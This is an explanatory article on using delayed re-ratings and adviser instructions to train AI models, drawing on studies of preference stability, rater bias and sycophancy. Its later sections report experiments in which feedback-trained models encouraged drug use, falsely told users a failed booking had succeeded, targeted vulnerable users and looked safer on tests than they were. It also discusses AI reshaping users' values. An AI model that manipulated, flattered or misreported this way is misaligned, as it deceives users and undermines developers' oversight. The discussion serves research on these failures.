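*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the longest gap between rounds. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies for a public dataset called PRISM and wrote a few sentences on how they wanted an AI to behave. In September 2025, 530 of them took part again. By then, the share of them who used chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

Participants' stated wishes had hardly changed. When shown what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited the text, mostly in small ways. Only one theme, a wish for personalised guidance, became clearly more common, rising from 42% to 50%.

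People easily agree with their own words, particularly when those words are general. A person could also endorse the same statement for years while their ratings drifted, since Chen and colleagues found only a loose link between stated priorities and ratings in the 2023 data.

Nobody in the 2025 study rated the 2023 replies again, but the study included an indirect test. Kirk and colleagues had trained two models on the old ratings, and participants compared these models' replies with those of two models without this training. The table shows which opening reply participants liked best.

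| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's 2023 ratings, adapted to the participant's own | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's 2023 ratings | 28.5% |
| Standard model | 22.0% |
| Standard or larger model, told about the participant in its instructions | 17.7% |

Ratings from 2023 were still a useful guide to what people liked two years later. Most of the benefit came from tastes that participants shared, and adapting models to individuals added little. Those shared tastes included a preference for longer replies. The models trained on the ratings were also more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale. A liking for flattery can evidently last, so stable ratings are not evidence that people would approve of the replies on reflection.

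Participants in the study also judged the models twice with almost no delay. After talking to all four models, they rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and ranked the four. The model with the highest rating came first in the ranking only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Judging four models on two different scales differs from choosing between two replies twice, but the result makes it hard to attribute the 32% disagreement in the smaller study to three days of reflection.

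| What people judged twice | Delay | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four chatbots, by rating and by ranking | Same session | 69% |
| Two replies, one at first "slightly better" | Three days | 59% |
| Two replies, one at first "much better" | Three days | 74% |
| Kidney patients, least to most stable pair | Within a session and up to two weeks | About 68% to 89% |
| Their own statement of how an AI should behave | Two years | 92% |

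The table shows no steady fall in agreement with time. Agreement seems to depend more on what people judged and how clear their preference was than on the delay, at least over these periods.

### What late raters misremember

Random mistakes roughly cancel out over many raters, but some errors in late ratings skew the results in one direction. The simplest problem is forgetting, since few users will remember the wording of one reply after six months. If researchers ask about it anyway, even the peak-end rule may no longer apply, and users may answer based on their general opinion of the assistant or how their life is going.

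A developer can show users the old conversation again, but they will read it knowing what happened. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error called *hindsight bias*. A café owner who has struggled with the rent for a year may find reply B's warning about rents too obvious to deserve much credit, even if the owner hadn't known about the risk at the time.

Memory also tends to be biased towards the option a person chose, an effect called *choice-supportive memory*. In experiments that Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson published in 2000, people chose between described options and later tried to recall which features had belonged to each. They tended to assign good features to the option they had chosen and bad features to the one they had rejected.

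People can defend a choice they never made. In a 2005 experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in some trials they used a card trick to hand over the other one. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%). Including suspicions that participants reported later, the researchers estimated that they detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Some participants justified their choice with details that only the face they had rejected had.

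Opening a café matters much more than choosing a face, and nobody will forget whether they did it. But the owner could easily forget having leaned towards reply B, and come to remember reply A as better argued than it was.

This would give persuasive replies an advantage. In the UK trial of personal advice, people who had followed the AI's suggestions rated them about one point higher on a five-point scale, even when the suggestions concerned hobbies. Suppose that this difference comes entirely from loyalty to one's own decision. A reply that 60% of users follow would then gain 0.6 points on average and one that 30% follow would gain 0.3, so the more persuasive reply would be rated 0.3 points higher without having helped anyone more.

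The direction check cannot detect this, because loyalty to past choices moves ratings in one direction, just as a real change of mind would. A developer would need to compare the ratings with something other than the user's opinion, such as whether the café covers its costs. Waiting also does not help when the assistant has given the user a lasting false belief or changed the values the user judges it by.

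### The people who don't answer

Late ratings also come from fewer people. Of the 1,410 who started the kidney study, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 of these completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. The researchers paid participants, and the study took about two weeks. The two-year follow-up reached 35% of the original participants.

Missing answers do the most harm when people's opinions affect whether they answer. Suppose 1,000 users received reply A and half of them are now pleased with it. If 30% of the pleased users and 10% of the others answer a survey, the developer receives 150 good ratings and 50 bad ones, and concludes that 75% are pleased. Without assumptions about the 800 who didn't answer, the developer can tell only that the true figure is between 15% and 95%.

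If nonresponse affected replies A and B equally, comparing them could still be informative. But if one reply leads disappointed users to abandon the product, their ratings will be missing from the data. In-app surveys are especially prone to this because they reach only people who come back. Paying a random sample of nonrespondents to answer would at least show how different they are from the people who responded.

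### One rating, many conversations

Even a complete set of late ratings is hard to train on. During the café's first year, its owner may ask an assistant about suppliers, wages, a leaking freezer and whether to give up. If the owner is satisfied at the end of that year, it is unclear which replies contributed.

Suppose a user has 100 conversations in six months, their quality varies independently, and the final rating is an exact average of their quality. The quality of any one conversation then correlates with the rating at only $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. Real ratings also reflect forgetting, luck and the rest of the user's life, so the true correlation would be lower. Asking about one conversation avoids the averaging, but the user must then remember it and separate its effects from those of the other 99.

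Re-ratings are therefore better suited to comparing whole versions of a model. A developer can randomly assign users to one of two versions for several months and then compare the groups. This produces only one trustworthy comparison, whereas training a reward model requires many thousands of comparisons between replies.

Delay is also a problem, because by the time a company collects ratings a year later, it has probably replaced the model they concern. Online platforms face the same problem when they change their feeds. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities compared their methods. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. They can't wait a year for each, so they use early results to estimate later ones.

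### Predicting late ratings from early ones

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a systematic way to do this. A *surrogate* is an early measure that stands in for a late outcome, as the size of a tumour stands in for survival in a cancer trial. The *surrogate index* combines several of them into one prediction. For an AI model, the procedure would be:

1. Take past users for whom the developer has both early signals, such as the first rating and whether they rephrased their question, and a rating six months later.
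2. Fit a formula that predicts the late rating from the early signals.
3. Give new users the old or the new version of the model at random and record only the early signals.
4. Apply the formula to each new user and compare the average predictions for the two versions.

In symbols, with $S$ for the early signals and $Y$ for the late rating, the index is

$$\mu(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s\,]$$

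and the estimated effect of the new version is the difference in the average of $\mu(S)$ between the two groups. (The full version also adjusts for facts about users that the model cannot affect, such as their age.)

The key assumption, called *surrogacy*, is that the early signals capture the new version's whole effect on the late outcome. If two similar users gave the same early signals, knowing which version each used must not improve the prediction of their late ratings. The developer cannot test this with these two sets of data alone, because neither contains both the version and the late rating. The method also requires random or otherwise fair assignment to versions, and the link between early signals and late ratings must be the same for past and new users.

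The method worked well in a test on a Californian job-training programme. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-run results from one site, Riverside, and tried to estimate them from the first six quarters of data. They used three other sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments relate to later employment. The estimate came close to the programme's actual effect over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of surrogates that have worked in several studies, instead of trusting the assumption in any one case.

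Businesses have had some success too. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked decisions based on a surrogate index against real revenue after 18 months. These decisions detectably beat the company's existing practice, while decisions that maximised revenue in the first months did not.

A simpler option, which is often good enough, is to use an early version of the same measure, such as activity in the first week as a guide to activity months later. Participants in the platform workshop agreed that this is hard to improve on. An AI developer might use a re-rating after one week to stand in for one after six months. Past data can mislead, because some cheerful people give high ratings both today and in six months, whatever the replies were like. Sigerson and colleagues therefore prefer formulas learned from earlier long-run experiments, though few companies have run enough of them.

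### When training targets the early signal

The assumption is most likely to fail when the developer trains the model to raise the early signal. In a made-up example, a user's first rating of a reply rises by one point for each point of substance and one point for each point of flattery. When the user rates the reply again six months later, each point of substance still adds one point, but each point of flattery subtracts half a point.

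In the past data, substance has a variance of 4 across replies and flattery has a variance of 1. A reply whose first rating is one point above average therefore has, on average, 0.8 points more substance and 0.2 points more flattery. Its late rating is expected to be $0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.7$ points higher, so the fitted index adds 0.7 for every extra point in the first rating.

| Change to the model | Substance | Flattery | First rating | Late rating predicted by index | Actual late rating |
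|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in past data | +0.8 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Better answers only | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| Training on first ratings | +1.0 | +3.0 | +4.0 | +2.8 | −0.5 |

The index is exactly right for the old mix but underestimates the improvement from better answers. In the last row, training raises first ratings through flattery because that is easier. The index predicts a large improvement, but users end up less satisfied than before. More past data would make the 0.7 more precise but would not improve the prediction.

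Measuring flattery separately would fix this example. The fitted index would then be the first rating minus 1.5 times the flattery score, which gives the correct −0.5 in the last row. But training the model on the improved index might produce another fault that pleases people at first and that nobody has measured, such as false confidence. Using the index only to evaluate finished models is safer. Even then, a company that tests twenty versions and releases the one with the highest index is selecting for the index's errors, though less strongly than training would.

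Sigerson and colleagues report a similar example of what one workshop participant called "metric gaming". If users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team may start sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 then rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

Complete reversals seem to be rare in ordinary product tests. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. The known exceptions often concern the quality of content. When Facebook switched off filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, their activity was higher after one month but lower after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

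Flattery from a chatbot looks more like clickbait than like an ordinary product change, so AI developers can take only limited reassurance from the 95% figure. These experiments also measured how much people used a service, not what they thought of it later, so a sycophantic assistant could keep its users for years without any reversal appearing in the data.

### Delayed surveys in practice

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos people see, have the longest public record of asking users what they think. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where five of seven platforms said they surveyed users about individual items, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" Platforms ask only a small sample of users, so they train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform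 reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

Most of these surveys ask about something the user has just seen. Some platforms instead ask about a session at the start of the next one. Meta has asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they experienced bullying, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. These last two kinds of survey collect remembered judgments, but the delay is days at most, and the judgments concern a whole session or week.

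Broader questions have proved hard to use. Two platforms told the workshop that they evaluated changes by asking users how satisfied they were with the product, but most changes had effects too small to detect. An internal Facebook document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions." In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed and found that well-being was no different in a group that had gone without recent changes for six months.

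AI companies have published much less. OpenAI has not explained how it measures the long-term satisfaction that it promised to weigh more heavily. Google and Meta, which both make chatbots, had staff at the 2026 workshop, but Sigerson and colleagues mention chatbots only as a case where a similar problem may exist. No AI company appears to have described asking users to rate particular replies again months later and training on the new ratings.

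It may be more realistic to use late ratings to check a model than to train it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) notes that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than records of behaviour, and suggests using them to check whether changes that increase engagement also make users better off. An AI developer could likewise keep training on early ratings and use re-ratings to check whether versions that score higher at first still do so after six months. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 answers for each version. If one user in five replies, the developer would have to invite 2,000 users per version, and would still have to find out what the other 1,600 thought.

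## Asking raters to judge as informed advisers

A second rating can take months because the user has to live through the consequences first. A developer who wants judgments sooner could ask raters to judge today as if they had the knowledge and distance that hindsight might give them. An *adviser instruction* tells raters to judge a reply as a well-informed person advising the user would. It is based on the idea of an ideal adviser. Some philosophers define a person's good as what such an adviser would want for that person.

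The instruction mixes two changes, distance from the situation and added information. Either can occur without the other:

| Who rates the café replies | Without figures on rents and closures | With the figures |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Neither change | Information only |
| A stranger who rates as an adviser | Distance only | Distance and information |

Telling raters to "judge as a well-informed adviser" can give them only an adviser's distance. An outside rater who reads this instruction knows no more about rents than before, though they may feel more entitled to an opinion. The facts have to come from the developer, the rater's own expertise or a tool such as an AI model that criticises the reply.

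### Somebody else's unfaithful partner

*Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) tested whether people reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. The researchers asked 104 students in relationships to imagine a partner confessing to sex with a close friend. About half imagined their own partner, and the rest imagined their best friend's. The students then answered questions about how much more information they needed, whether they would look for a compromise, how far they had considered other people's perspectives, and how many ways things might turn out. Those thinking about a friend scored one standard deviation higher on a combined measure of "wise reasoning".

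Two further experiments, with 120 students and 469 older and younger adults, tested whether instructions could create the same distance. People who thought about their own problem using their own name, as if watching from outside, scored higher than those who used "I" and "me". Grossmann and Kross conclude that the outside view eliminates the gap between reasoning about oneself and about a friend. Their combined estimate of the remaining gap is 0.15 standard deviations, but the confidence interval, from −0.98 to 1.28, is far too wide to show that the gap has gone. The original effect also shrank, from about 25% of the variation in scores in the first experiment to 5% in the third, although the problems and the comparisons differed.

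Answers score higher for seeking compromise, so a high score doesn't guarantee a good decision. Someone who promptly leaves an unfaithful partner scores low, even though leaving may be right. Compromise is also easier to recommend than to live with. All three experiments used imagined betrayals, and none measured outcomes. In *Boosting wisdom* (2012), the same two psychologists had found similar benefits with real worries, such as unemployed people's career prospects in a recession. A later study of the paradox by Wentao Xu and colleagues found relatively small effects, according to PsyPost's *New study examines the psychological mechanisms underlying Solomon's paradox*.

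The part of the score that covers imagining several possible futures does seem useful for rating advice. A rater who imagines four futures for the café has more reason to want reply B's closure figures than one who can imagine only one. But nobody in these experiments rated a reply, from an AI or anyone else.

### High-minded advice

A biology graduate who has always wanted to be a doctor gets a place at medical school, just after a pharmaceutical company has offered a well-paid job. The dilemma is close to the café user's, and Danziger, Montal and Barkan (2012), in *Idealistic Advice and Pragmatic Choice*, found that people resolve it differently for themselves and for others. They ran similar comparisons with other decisions:

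| Decision | Idealistic option | Chose it themselves | Recommended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner for a class project | The pleasant one, not the punctual one | 52% | 76% |
| Career | Medical school, not the job | 43% | 69% |
| Real dilemmas that people recalled | Principle or self-fulfilment, not practical concerns | 35% | 51% |

Danziger and colleagues explain this by psychological distance, which draws attention to why someone would do something rather than how. In the class-project study, advisers rated the importance of a pleasant atmosphere at 7.7 out of 10 and punctuality at 6.9. Choosers rated punctuality higher, at 7.4, and atmosphere at 6.8. An earlier study by Kray and Gonzalez (1999) found that advisers tend to rely on a single important attribute, while choosers spread their attention more evenly.

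The advice may be better, rather than just more idealistic, because people facing a decision may let tomorrow's inconvenience crowd out what they care about. But two results show that this short-sightedness is not the whole explanation. Of the advisers who first imagined what they would choose in the graduate's place, 54% recommended medical school, compared with 75% of those who had imagined giving advice. Apparently many of them had not considered the drawbacks until they imagined making the choice themselves. And when a stranger asked students about unpaid sessions in a doctoral student's experiments the following week, they recommended that the stranger give 44 minutes on average but offered only 6 minutes of their own time. Students offered 27 minutes when the sessions were three months away and would probably never happen. People seem to find ideals more attractive when someone else,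 or no one, has to make the sacrifice.

None of the six studies checked whether people who followed the idealistic advice were glad they had. In the café example, distance alone might even lead raters to prefer reply A, which praises the dream, over reply B, which is about rent. A developer could counter this by asking raters, before they choose, how the user would carry out each reply's advice. Danziger and colleagues similarly had advisers answer four questions about how to stay healthy, and 45% then recommended medical school, close to the choosers' 43%. Each group had only about 40 people, and the questions had nothing to do with careers, so the result needs repeating before anyone bases an instruction on it.

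### Caution on someone else's behalf

Other research finds that advisers are too careful. *Advice versus choice* (Dana and Cain, 2015), a review, describes a meta-analysis of 18 studies in which people took fewer risks for others than for themselves, but only when the other person could lose something. Doctors choose more cautious treatments for patients than for themselves, although patients expect no difference. Dana and Cain suggest that people feel others' losses more strongly than others' gains, and that advisers expect more blame for a loss than credit for a success.

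Risks that people admire, such as asking someone on a date, are an exception, because people recommend them more readily than they take them. Opening a café may or may not be such a risk, since it is a brave step towards a dream but could also lose someone their savings.

The two biases can be put into the earlier café example, with +10 for success, −10 for failure and 0 for keeping the job. Suppose that a cautious adviser counts losses one and a half times, and that an idealistic one adds 3 points to opening the café for following a dream. With $p$ as the chance of success, an adviser with both biases favours opening when

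$$10p - 1.5 \times 10(1-p) + 3 > 0$$

which means when $p$ is above 48%. The table gives the other thresholds. All the numbers are invented.

| Who judges | Favours opening if the chance of success is above | At 40% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, by their own values | 50% | Keep the job | Open |
| Cautious adviser | 60% | Keep the job | Open |
| Idealistic adviser | 35% | Open | Open |
| Adviser with both biases | 48% | Keep the job | Open |

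The adviser with both biases almost agrees with the user, only because the two errors happen to cancel. A developer who sees good agreement on cafés could not assume the same for medical questions, where there may be no dream to offset the caution. In this example, correcting the belief that 80% of such cafés succeed changes everyone's verdict except the idealist's, while changing the standpoint without correcting that belief changes no one's.

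### Raters who know they are teaching

People who rate replies for a developer usually know that their ratings will train an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) found in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* that this knowledge alone can change behaviour. They used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject insultingly low ones.

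In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers. About half knew that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and this group rejected more offers of $3 or less than the others did. They might have been trying to get better offers for themselves later, so in the second experiment some people were told that only others would meet the AI. These people rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to meet it themselves.

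Players gave up very little money by rejecting an offer. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or 0.6 cents on average. Feeling watched may also explain some of the extra fairness, because the AI-training groups saw a picture of a webcam in every round and the control group did not.

The team then ran five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news release from Washington University in St. Louis. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman and colleagues report that people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, even though they knew their new answers would not train anything. Developers therefore may not be able to recover annotators' ordinary preferences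 just by telling them that today's ratings are for research.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) tested whether people who train an AI follow intuition or a plan. The AI was learning how to respond to proposals, so participants had a financial reason to teach it to accept unfair offers. They rejected those offers anyway, and Treiman and colleagues infer that they relied more on intuition. But a person could also decide, after careful thought, that fairness is worth giving up 15 cents.

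Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this research to argue that ratings are more like survey answers than observations of a stable preference. In the café example, a rater may ask what an AI *should* say to people with savings at stake, and choose reply B as a rule for everyone, even if they'd enjoy reading reply A. A rater who thinks this way understands the task rather well, because the reward model will extend each choice to other people's requests. But the rating then records the rater's view of how AIs should behave, which may differ from what this user needs. Asking raters to judge as advisers gives them a second role, and they may resolve any conflict between the two roles by teaching the norm that sounds most responsible.

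The participants in these experiments did not rate advice, and the fairness norm was unusually simple. Most people can recognise an unfair split of $10, but they disagree about whether an assistant should encourage someone to leave a secure job.

### Better-informed raters

AI-written criticism is the best-known way to give raters more information. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2022 that critiques from a language model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 the company described a model that criticised computer code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring errors, but the model also reported some bugs that didn't exist. A critique of the café reply could point out that the reply gives no closure rate, but it could also invent a rate, which a rater in a hurry might believe.

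A single relevant fact can change a rating substantially. In the shopping study, customers lowered their rating of one chatbot by more than a point after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. They were still judging their own purchases, so the information changed their ratings without giving them any distance from the decision. Extra time is less certain to help, because slower answers in the kidney study were slightly less consistent, though this may be because the cases were harder.

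Expert raters should already know relevant facts that others would have to look up. The teachers, counsellors and other professionals who ranked advice for Kumar and colleagues also rated each reply on six qualities. They generally gave the older GPT-4o slightly higher marks than GPT-5, but also found it slightly more inclined to please. The study had no comparison group of lay raters, so it can't show that the professionals noticed anything other people would have missed. Kumar and colleagues also say that the people they call "experts" may not technically be experts.

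The professionals' rankings didn't match their criticisms well. They had named one thing they would change in each reply, and an AI model then edited some of the replies to follow these suggestions. When raters in the follow-up study compared four edited versions, they ranked the human comments edited this way last, both overall and for long-term benefit. The suggestions had made replies less sycophantic, but these comments may have ranked last because they were short. They averaged 120 words, while the comments that the AI had edited without suggestions averaged 317. A developer who collects only experts' rankings could therefore reward length and miss the more useful criticisms that the same experts write.

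*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) compares writers instead of raters. Participants rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures. They thought that expert advice fitted the person's situation better (by 0.39 standard deviations) and that AI advice was more likely to mislead someone with little financial knowledge (by 0.30). The second judgment is close to what raters would be told to do as informed advisers, since participants had to consider a reader who might know less than they did. The ratings don't show whether such readers would actually have been misled.

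### Outsiders and users

The most direct test would be to have users and informed outsiders rate the same sycophantic replies. No published study appears to have done this, although several come close.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose cases in which readers thought the writer was wrong but GPT-4o sided with the writer. Across two studies, 1,604 people either imagined being the writer or discussed a conflict of their own with an AI. Agreement from the AI made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted and preferred the AI that agreed with them. The forum's readers were not involved in the quarrels, but they knew only one side and judged the writer rather than the AI's reply.

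*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one that put accuracy first, one that was mildly sycophantic, one that was strongly sycophantic and one with no special instructions. In an automatic test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then used these versions to discuss policy or get feedback on their emails, and they found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

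An outside judge would clearly favour the accurate version on the first test. For the emails, the outside judge was another AI model, which graded each draft without knowing which version had helped and found no significant difference in final quality. Users who preferred the more agreeable assistant therefore lost no measurable quality in their emails, and an informed adviser might have accepted their choice. The users may also have noticed a real difference in how respectful the two versions were. Naveed and Fain had told the accurate version to stay respectful, but a test of factual accuracy doesn't measure whether it did.

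OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the nearest case from an actual product, since some expert testers had doubts about a model that ordinary users seemed to like. But the testers had more information and more distance than the users, so we can't tell from this episode which of these led them to judge the model differently.

### Two instructions for the café

A developer might write the adviser instruction like this:

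> You are a wise and experienced adviser who knows what is good for people. Choose the reply that will lead this user to the right decision.

It supplies no facts and makes the rater's own idea of a good life the standard. A rater who thinks that sensible people keep their jobs will choose reply B, and one who thinks that life is too short for offices will choose reply A. A second version ties the rater to the user's aims (the details and figures are again invented):

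> The user wants to work with food and can afford to lose £20,000, but not the flat. About four in ten comparable cafés succeed. Judge the replies as a friend who knows this. Choose the reply that better helps the user decide according to their own aims, even if they might then do something you wouldn't. Don't favour a reply just because it agrees with the user or recommends the safer option. If you can't tell which is better, say so.

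The second version partly answers the objection from *paternalism*, which is that raters shouldn't decide how a stranger should live. Raters judge how well a reply helps the user decide, not which decision it leads to. A rater could prefer Reply B even if they expect the user to open the café anyway. A reply that hid encouraging evidence to protect the user should lose, because it would leave the user less able to judge.

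But some users don't want help deciding. They may have weighed the risks for a year and now want a list of suppliers, or just some encouragement before a difficult week. A rater who penalises every reply without a warning would still be overruling them. Developers could let users ask for an outside view, and some users would ask. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people tried three styles of AI, and those who picked the challenging one were more likely than those who picked the agreeable one to say it gave the most objective advice. But they were a minority, so offering the choice would leave most users with the agreement they prefer.

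Raters also may not know what the user values. Danziger and colleagues tested a remedy in the class-project study by telling advisers which partner the student preferred. 70% of advisers recommended the pleasant partner when the student preferred that one, and 50% still did when the student preferred the punctual one. The information influenced advisers, but half of them overrode the student's practical preference. Telling raters which option the user favours also risks rewarding sycophancy again, because the easiest way to respect a preference is to agree with it. It's safer to tell raters the user's aims. An aim such as "I can't lose the flat" limits what good advice could be without revealing whether the user hopes to hear yes or no. If the conversation doesn't reveal any aims, the better reply may be to ask about them.

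Undue caution is harder to remove by instruction, since raters who feel responsible for a stranger's savings may not notice their own caution. Dana and Cain warn that making advisers accountable can worsen it, which is a problem for developers who check annotators' work and drop those who judge badly. They recommend asking advisers "What would you do?" instead of "What should I do?" In the medical-school dilemma, imagining their own choice brought advisers closer to choosers, but it did so by making them less idealistic, not less cautious.

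The question relies on projection, as advisers assume that other people want what they want. Dana and Cain defend this by arguing that most people are in the majority most of the time. But a person who wants to give up a salary to run a café is probably not in the majority, and a rater who would never consider it will recommend keeping the salary. For unusual plans, the user's stated aims are a better guide than the rater's own choice.

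Nobody appears to have compared either instruction with an ordinary request for a preference between AI replies, judging the results by users' later outcomes. A cheaper first test would have the four kinds of rater in the opening table judge the same replies. If strangers with the figures choose much the same replies whether or not they receive the adviser instruction, the developer can drop the instruction and just supply the facts. The developer could also show users which reply the advisers chose and why, and ask whether those reasons respected what the users were trying to do. Users can answer on the same day, even if they dislike the choice.

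## When the AI changes the person who judges

The case for later ratings rests mostly on knowledge. After a year in the café, the owner knows what the rent did to their savings, so their opinion of the advice deserves more trust than the one they gave on reading it. But a year of conversations with an assistant can also change what the owner cares about. The problem for the developer can be set out in steps:

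1. People trust a later judgment over an earlier one because the later self knows more.
2. Conversations can change what a person values as well as what they know.
3. A later rating doesn't show which of the two has changed.
4. Training makes a model more likely to do whatever raised its ratings.
5. So a model trained on later approval can gain either by giving better advice or by making users easier to please.

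The second step is plausible, since people in the month-long trial of warm and cold AI grew more attached to the AI over time. The problem is separate from faulty memory, because a user may remember every reply perfectly and still have come to like different things.

All of this can happen without the model planning it. If some of its replies happen to give users a taste for flattery, and those users then rate it higher, training will favour such replies. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls a gradual version of this "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives become part of what its users want.

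### What models learn from approval

Researchers have tested the fourth step most directly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a small open model that already had safety training. Other AI models simulated the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained the small model on these ratings over several rounds.

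The model learned to encourage users who were tempted by drugs or violence, because those users liked it. It also learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. In one version, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else.

The remedies only partly worked. A second AI model removed harmful-looking conversations from the training data, which stopped the lies about bookings, but the model being trained then learned to talk users out of booking at all. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

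Most of these simulated users had a fixed weakness that the model exploited, so the experiments show a model learning to influence feedback rather than to change what people value. In one task that came closer to changing values, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic, and none of their experiments used real users.

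Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, that the influence can also spread to users who don't want it. They trained a model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and then tested it on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum about quarrels. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the model became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to tell posters who were at fault that they weren't in the wrong.

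Asking for honesty gave posters no measurable protection. Among those at fault, the rate at which the model sided with them rose by 11 points for posters who asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 for those who made no request. The model still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who weren't about as well as before, but it sided with both more readily. When users' wishes were visible during training, the model mostly favored those seeking validation instead, siding with them at least 96% of the time whether or not they were at fault.

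One group's preference for reassurance can therefore change what the AI tells everyone. If hearing more reassurance taught other users to want it, the next round of training would make the AI offer it even more readily. Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated users fixed preferences, so they did not test this loop.

There is less evidence from real products. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 system that learned from real users' positive reactions. This approach brought a gain in live use, but it also created pressure to game the reward, which the developers had to balance against helpfulness and safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies in which products optimised for engagement fostered psychological dependence, which is closer to a change in the user.

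### Whose preferences count

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the standard for scoring actions stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They treat the person's preferences, written $\theta$, as part of the situation that the AI's actions can change. Each possible $\theta$ has its own scoring function $R_\theta$, so the same action can get several scores, and the developer has to choose which one to use.

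In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a believer by the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his ordinary self. The two Bobs score these actions very differently:

| Who scores the action | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose that Bob starts as his ordinary self and the AI acts three times. The table compares three rules for whose preferences count.

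| Rule | Always leave alone | Always show | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 | Leave alone |
| Current: Bob as he is at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show |
| Final: Bob as he ends up | 30 | 300 | Show |

Under the current rule, the AI loses points once, when it converts Bob, and gains points at every later step. Over $H$ steps, converting him scores $100H-200$ and leaving him alone scores $10H$, so converting him scores higher when $H$ is at least 3. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for irreversible changes. If the person's average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, changing them is the best policy over a long enough horizon.

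The final rule is worse still, because it leaves ordinary Bob's objection out of the total. It is also the closest of the three to asking users again later. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF similar to this rule too, since raters judge a reply after it may have persuaded them.

Counting only initial preferences can trap people, although it looks safer. If Bob happens to be a believer when the developer records his preferences, the best policy by this standard is to keep him one. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial wish will push him into poetry and keep him there.

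Changing how long the developer waits doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait is rewarded only over a short period, because users lose trust in the source, whereas converting Bob is rewarded only over a longer one. A delayed rating could therefore discourage clickbait but encourage converting Bob.

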